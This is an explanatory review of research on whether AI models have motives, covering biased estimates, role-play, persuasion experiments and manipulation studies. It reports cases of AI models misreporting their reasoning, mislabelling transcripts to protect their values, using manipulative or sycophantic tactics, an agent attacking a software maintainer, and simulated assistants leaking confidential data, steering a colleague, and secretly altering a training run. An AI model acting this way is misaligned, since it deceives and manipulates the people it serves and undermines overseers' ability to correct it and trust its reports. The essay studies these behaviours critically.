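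In one case, an estimate below 40 million would benefit the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 48 million, then 41 million and finally 36 million, while insisting in its reasoning that it was giving its honest view. So its behaviour was better evidence of what influenced it than its own account was.

A wish to please the user may explain part of the effect, because Claude models still favoured the user, though less strongly, when the estimate decided only whether the user or the user's friend would choose the charity. The influence was about as strong when no charity was involved and the only consequence was that the user and the friend would have to run 200 metres naked. Betley and colleagues don't claim that models pursue the same values in other situations.

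A bet about giraffes changed a model's answer, but having 1,000 lives at stake didn't improve its essay. This may be because the model could see which number would produce the outcome, whereas a better essay would only improve its chance of winning. The estimates might therefore reflect a habit of leaning towards one of two answers rather than a general readiness to work for an outcome. But in an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

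### Is the model only answering cues or playing a part?

In the 1970s, several teams tried to teach sign language to apes. Herbert Terrace, who led one of the projects, later studied videos of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs copied or responded to what a teacher had just signed. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare this work with research on whether AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own. They say the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, read human traits into the animals and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing, and they warn AI researchers against doing the same.

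The comparison fits Nahum and colleagues' study well in one respect. Telling a model there is no point in trying hard is very close to telling it not to try, so worse work may only show that it follows instructions. Better work after urging a model to do well or calling it world-class may only show the same thing. Models could also choose tasks with a $1,000 reward because they learned from text about people, who have a use for money.

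Cues explain the donation advice less completely, because Slama and colleagues, who include Summerfield, measured preferences and advice in separate conversations, so nothing in the first could prompt the model in the second. But training could have given a model favourable associations with some recipients, which would affect both answers even if the model had no desire to help them.

The labelling experiment also goes beyond anecdote, because it compares labelling rates when only the stated consequence changes. However, a model might simply be responding to a cue by avoiding whichever label the prompt describes as something to discourage. This would produce wrong labels in the standard version and correct ones in the reversed version, even if the model had no view about future models. The same sentence had little effect on other companies' models, so the habit would have to be much stronger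 in Claude. Researchers could test this explanation with transcripts in which a model refuses something harmless, such as translating a recipe. If Claude cared about the consequence, it should label those refusals correctly, whereas a model that was only avoiding a label would still mislabel them.

The preference may instead belong to a character the model is playing. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a research report supervised by Patrick Butlin, gives this idea some support. Its author measured which tasks Gemma-3-27B chose and trained a probe to predict those choices from the model's internal activity. Gemma normally avoided harmful requests, but when told to play a sadist it preferred them to every other kind of task. When Gemma played an aesthete or a practical Midwesterner, the original probe still predicted its new preferences fairly well, but the probe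 failed for the sadist. Changing the activity the probe had identified shifted choices by about 17 percentage points, but only when the model had no strong preference between the tasks.

So taking on a role can change how a model represents tasks internally, as well as what it says about them. This would explain why models' ratings are so humanlike, and why Claude protects refusals that fit the character Anthropic trained it to have. The consequence would still affect Claude's behavior, because Claude gives false labels even if it does so to protect the character's values. If the preference belongs to the character, Claude should stop protecting the refusals when it plays someone who wants future models to be more obedient.

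## Experiments on whether models try to influence people

The ability to influence people is separate from the desire to do so. Researchers can ask whether a model is able to change minds, whether it uses manipulative means when given a goal, whether it learns to influence people because training rewards it, and whether it wants to influence them. A model could do the first three without wanting anything, and few experiments test whether it wants to influence people.

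### What counts as manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation in terms of four features:

- **Incentive.** Influencing people in this way would earn the system more reward in training.
- **Intent.** We can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective.
- **Covertness.** The person doesn't realise how the system is trying to change what she believes, wants or does.
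- **Harm.** The influence leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been.

A system with an incentive to manipulate people won't necessarily do so, because it may never learn to act on that incentive. The intent that Carroll and colleagues describe is also less than a motive in the everyday sense, and they say that attributing it to a system doesn't imply anything about whether the system has a mind.

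People disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. If it doesn't, a system that misled someone once, while trying out actions at random in training, would count as having manipulated them. If it does, we need a way to measure intent, and researchers haven't agreed on one. The philosopher Baron takes a middle view, that a manipulator must be pursuing some aim and be reckless about how they pursue it, but needn't intend to manipulate anyone. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intent to an AI system based on what its designers or users intend, what the product is for, or what effects people could have foreseen. On this approach, a gym's chatbot would intend to stop members from cancelling because the gym does. That may help a court decide who is liable, but it isn't evidence of what the chatbot wants.

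Whether manipulation must be covert is also disputable. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, give the example of guilt trips. A man may know that his mother is trying to make him feel guilty and give in anyway. The word "manipulation" here means influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning, whether or not the person notices it or anyone intends it.

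By this definition, the words alone rarely show whether someone is manipulating. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) lists "I worry about you" among the emotional phrases that models can use to bypass people's judgment. A chatbot's "I'm worried you'll regret it" could have that effect, or it could remind the user of a good reason to wait. Srivastav and colleagues call such patterns "hidden intentions" and found examples of all ten of their categories in publicly available models. But the categories include vague answers and insecure computer code, and the researchers accept that the patterns can arise without anyone intending them. So their findings don't show that the models intended anything in the ordinary sense.

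### How well models change minds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a model or a person, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters could choose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

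| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control (points) | The models' lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models' advantage seems to come mainly from how much information they can produce. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, the coached debaters did just as well. In another experiment, which tested behaviour as well as opinion, the model was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

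Earlier experiments by Hackenburg and others (2025) supported the same conclusion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in those experiments, filling replies with facts mattered more than using a larger model or tailoring the message to the person.

Models change opinions much less when people can talk about whatever they like. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued its case moved them by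 0.36. One reason is that 40 per cent of the people whose chatbots had the secret instructions never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added prompts to get users talking about the economy.

In all these experiments, researchers told the models what to argue for. Velez and colleagues had the same models argue for basic income when talking to its opponents and against it when talking to its supporters, so the models' success can't be evidence that they wanted people to hold either opinion.

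### Manipulative means for someone else's goal

A model with a goal may still choose between honest and manipulative ways of reaching it. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They had participants form a view about a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement. Some discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, such as getting them to oppose the policy. In one version, the researchers also told the model to use particular manipulative tactics, such as appealing to fear or making false promises. In the other, they specified no tactics and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. A third group just read cards that favoured one side.

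The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations, using another model as the judge. These tactics appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the researchers had told the model to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when they had given it only the goal. So a model with a goal may sometimes use manipulative tactics without being told to. But some of those replies may be less manipulative than the label implies. For example, an argument for flood defences will usually mention floods, and a judge could count that as an appeal to fear.

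The researchers gave the model a goal in both versions, so the comparison can't show whether it has any motive of its own to influence people. This is easy to miss because DeepMind's announcement, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), describes the comparison as one between telling the model to be manipulative and not telling it to. To look for a motive of the model's own, researchers would need to give it no goal and check whether its replies still pushed people consistently towards one outcome.

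Using more manipulative tactics didn't reliably make the model more successful. In the policy studies, both versions changed people's minds more often than the cards did. The version told to manipulate people did no better than the other in those studies, but it did better on some measures in the finance and health studies. In the policy conversations, people were less likely to change their beliefs if the model had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to if it had maligned a group of people.

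In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, such as making a lonely user more dependent on it. The researchers scored the conversations with several existing methods for detecting manipulation, and the scores had no clear relation to how much people's beliefs changed.

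*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. In its experiment, 13 models each held 1,000 conversations with simulated users, and the more a model manipulated, the less its users resisted (a correlation of −0.89). But GPT-4o played every user, and another copy of GPT-4o judged both the manipulation and the resistance. The correlation may therefore reflect how manipulation usually goes in GPT-4o's training texts, rather than how people respond to it.

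Yue and colleagues also found large differences between models. DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 each averaged more than 30 out of 150 for manipulation. GPT-5.4 scored lower, although it is about as capable. These scores are weak evidence about motives, because every model had a hidden instruction that set its main objective. When the researchers changed DeepSeek's instructions, its tactics changed a great deal, as one would expect if they served whatever objective it was given.

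### Learning to influence people because it pays

Training can give a model an incentive to influence people even if no developer intends it. If developers reward replies that users approve of, the model can get more reward by giving better help or by making users easier to please. In 2025, Williams and colleagues studied this by training models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to target the few users they could win over. Srivastav and colleagues describe the result as a model that may respond appropriately to most people but subtly steer the advice it gives someone who seems vulnerable. A developer who tested such a model while posing as a level-headed user could easily miss the problem.

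A model that treats vulnerable users differently may be doing so deliberately, or it may only have learned to associate certain messages with certain replies. Suppose that users who write "you're the only one who understands me" tend to reward agreement, and other users don't. Training will then make agreement more likely after messages like that one, even if the model can't recognize who is easy to influence. But the model might instead have learned to seek approval, and to look for the people most likely to give it.

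As with the chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings, researchers could use unfamiliar situations to test whether a model flatters people out of habit or because it wants approval. For example, a lonely user might mention that she gives low ratings to anyone who flatters her. A model that wanted approval should stop flattering her, while a model with the habit would probably continue, because the rest of her message would still prompt flattery. A model that wanted approval might also ask a new user questions to find out how persuadable they were, even if it had never been rewarded for doing so.

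Something similar happened with a real product in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. Srivastav and colleagues mention that it endorsed plainly harmful ideas, such as hugging a cactus. If the model was seeking approval, it did so poorly, since its indiscriminate praise led OpenAI to withdraw it. This suggests that training had strengthened a habit too much, but it isn't conclusive, because people who badly want to be liked can also overdo compliments.

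Sycophancy has persisted since then, according to Anthropic's 2026 figures for Claude's relationship advice. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, sycophantic feedback was among the three most common tactics, averaging more than 3 out of 10 across the 13 models, while sycophantic answers averaged less than 1. Those models were pursuing hidden objectives, so their scores don't show how often they would flatter people in ordinary use.

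### Influence that nobody asked for

Models often try to persuade people without being told to, at least on a broad definition of persuasion. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, 2026) examined five models and found persuasive techniques, mostly appeals to logic and evidence, in virtually all of their everyday conversations. But good advice usually comes with reasons, so we would expect the same from a model that had only learned to write helpful answers.

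A better-known case from 2026 involved an agent called MJ Rathbun. It ran on OpenClaw, software that gives a model broad permission to act on someone's behalf. The agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a free programming library for drawing graphs, and one of the library's maintainers rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him. Lynch and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision.

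If that is right, the agent was trying to influence a particular person for a purpose. However, people whose work has been rejected often write angry posts online, and the agent may have been continuing a familiar kind of story. The person running it may also have given it a combative personality or encouraged the attack. Researchers can't tell from one incident which explanation is right, because they can't go back and change what the agent stood to gain.

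Simulations let researchers repeat a situation and vary it. In one by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 was Atlas, an assistant to a fictional team at Anthropic. The company was about to announce that a new model could withstand an attack using 150 examples of bad behaviour. Atlas found an older test in which the model had failed against an attack using 15. It raised this with managers, who eventually told it to drop the matter. After the announcement, a colleague resigned and the old results disappeared from a shared drive. Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message.

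Atlas then listed its "human allies" in its private reasoning, and described a junior researcher called Jenny as "scared but possibly willing to act". It gave her the evidence, told her that researchers at other companies were praising the false claim, and warned her that the files might soon disappear. It also told her that it wasn't asking her to be a whistleblower, and that she could lose her job if she acted. When she hesitated, it promised her every document it had. It then drafted an innocent-sounding question about the test, and she posted it where people at other companies could see it.

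Atlas wasn't obviously manipulating Jenny, since it gave her real reasons and told her about the risks. But it seems to have been trying to influence her, because it turned to her only when it couldn't reach the auditors itself, and much of what it told her made acting seem more urgent or easier. The simulation's story also might have led an assistant to be expected to do this. Atlas's instructions told it to do the right thing even when it was hard, and in its supposed history it had earned praise for earlier warnings. Another model played Jenny and the rest of the staff. The researchers had told it never to suggest going outside the company, but Jenny kept coming back to Atlas to ask what had happened.

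Following the formal test of intention, the researchers could compare these explanations by rerunning the simulation with a message telling Atlas that the auditors already had the files. Atlas would have little reason to keep trying to influence Jenny if it wanted outsiders to learn the truth, but it might well continue if it was playing the part of a whistleblower's helper.

It is unclear how often models steer people in this way. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automatic method for recognising it, because each message can seem reasonable by itself. They counted only the runs in which the model itself sent confidential information outside the company. Of the 13 models, each run 20 times, Claude Opus 4.7 did this three times, six did it once, and six, including Opus 4.5, never did. We can therefore learn very little about steering from these counts, though the researchers saw similar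 or more open attempts to steer people in some runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had also searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, so even an accurate count wouldn't show how often models steer people in ordinary use.

In another of their simulations, a researcher called Maya had found out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had secretly altered a training run it objected to. Gemini's private reasoning described the intended effect on her more directly. It included the plan "Confess and appeal to her morality" and the hope that a confession would start an investigation and stop the project. This is close to what Carroll and colleagues mean by intent, since the model was working out how its words to Maya would serve an objective. But a model's written reasoning may not show what produced its behaviour. In the main version of this scenario, Gemini wrote in 12 of 20 runs that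 it might be in a test, so it may have been behaving as it thought a character in such a test would.

### Asking models whether they want to persuade people

A more direct approach is to ask models whether they want to influence people. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (Nelwan and Wicaksono, 2026) used yes-or-no questions about 135 traits, including a desire to persuade people to share the model's goals. It tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, which are older and much smaller than current chatbots. Most traits had 100 test questions. On all but 45 of the questions about this desire, Llama gave a probability of at least 99 per cent to the answer that a model with the desire would give. Aya did so on all but five.

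With near certainty, Aya chose answers that, taken at face value, express a desire to persuade people. But the collection also includes questions meant to identify someone who has a disability, and Aya chose the matching answer with the same confidence on all but two of those. This is probably because many of the questions contain statements that almost anyone would agree with, so a matching answer is poor evidence of the trait.

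Nelwan and Wicaksono also changed the models' answers by steering, which means adding something to a model's internal activity while it works. For each trait, they calculated the average difference in activity between answers that matched the trait and answers that didn't, then added that difference at three layers. On the 45 questions Llama had been less sure about, this raised the probability of the answer expressing a wish to persuade people by an average of 36 percentage points. It made almost no difference on the five questions Aya had been less sure about. The same method moved Llama 40 points towards the answers expected of someone with a disability, so steering can change a model's answers about a trait without giving it that trait.

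Changing a model's inner states, known as steering, can make it report a wish to persuade people, but those states may control only how it answers a questionnaire. A model could give the answer it was steered towards and then explain that it held no such belief. On six other traits, a second model judged that Llama's explanations endorsed the trait 47.5 per cent of the time before steering and 64 per cent afterwards, so steering affected the explanations as well as the "yes" or "no" answers.

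Researchers would learn more by applying the same steering while the model was helping someone with an unrelated task. If the model then started trying to win the user over to its goals, and did so less when steered the other way, the state would affect behaviour in some of the ways we expect a desire to. If only the model's answers about itself changed, researchers would have no reason to think they had found a desire to persuade people.
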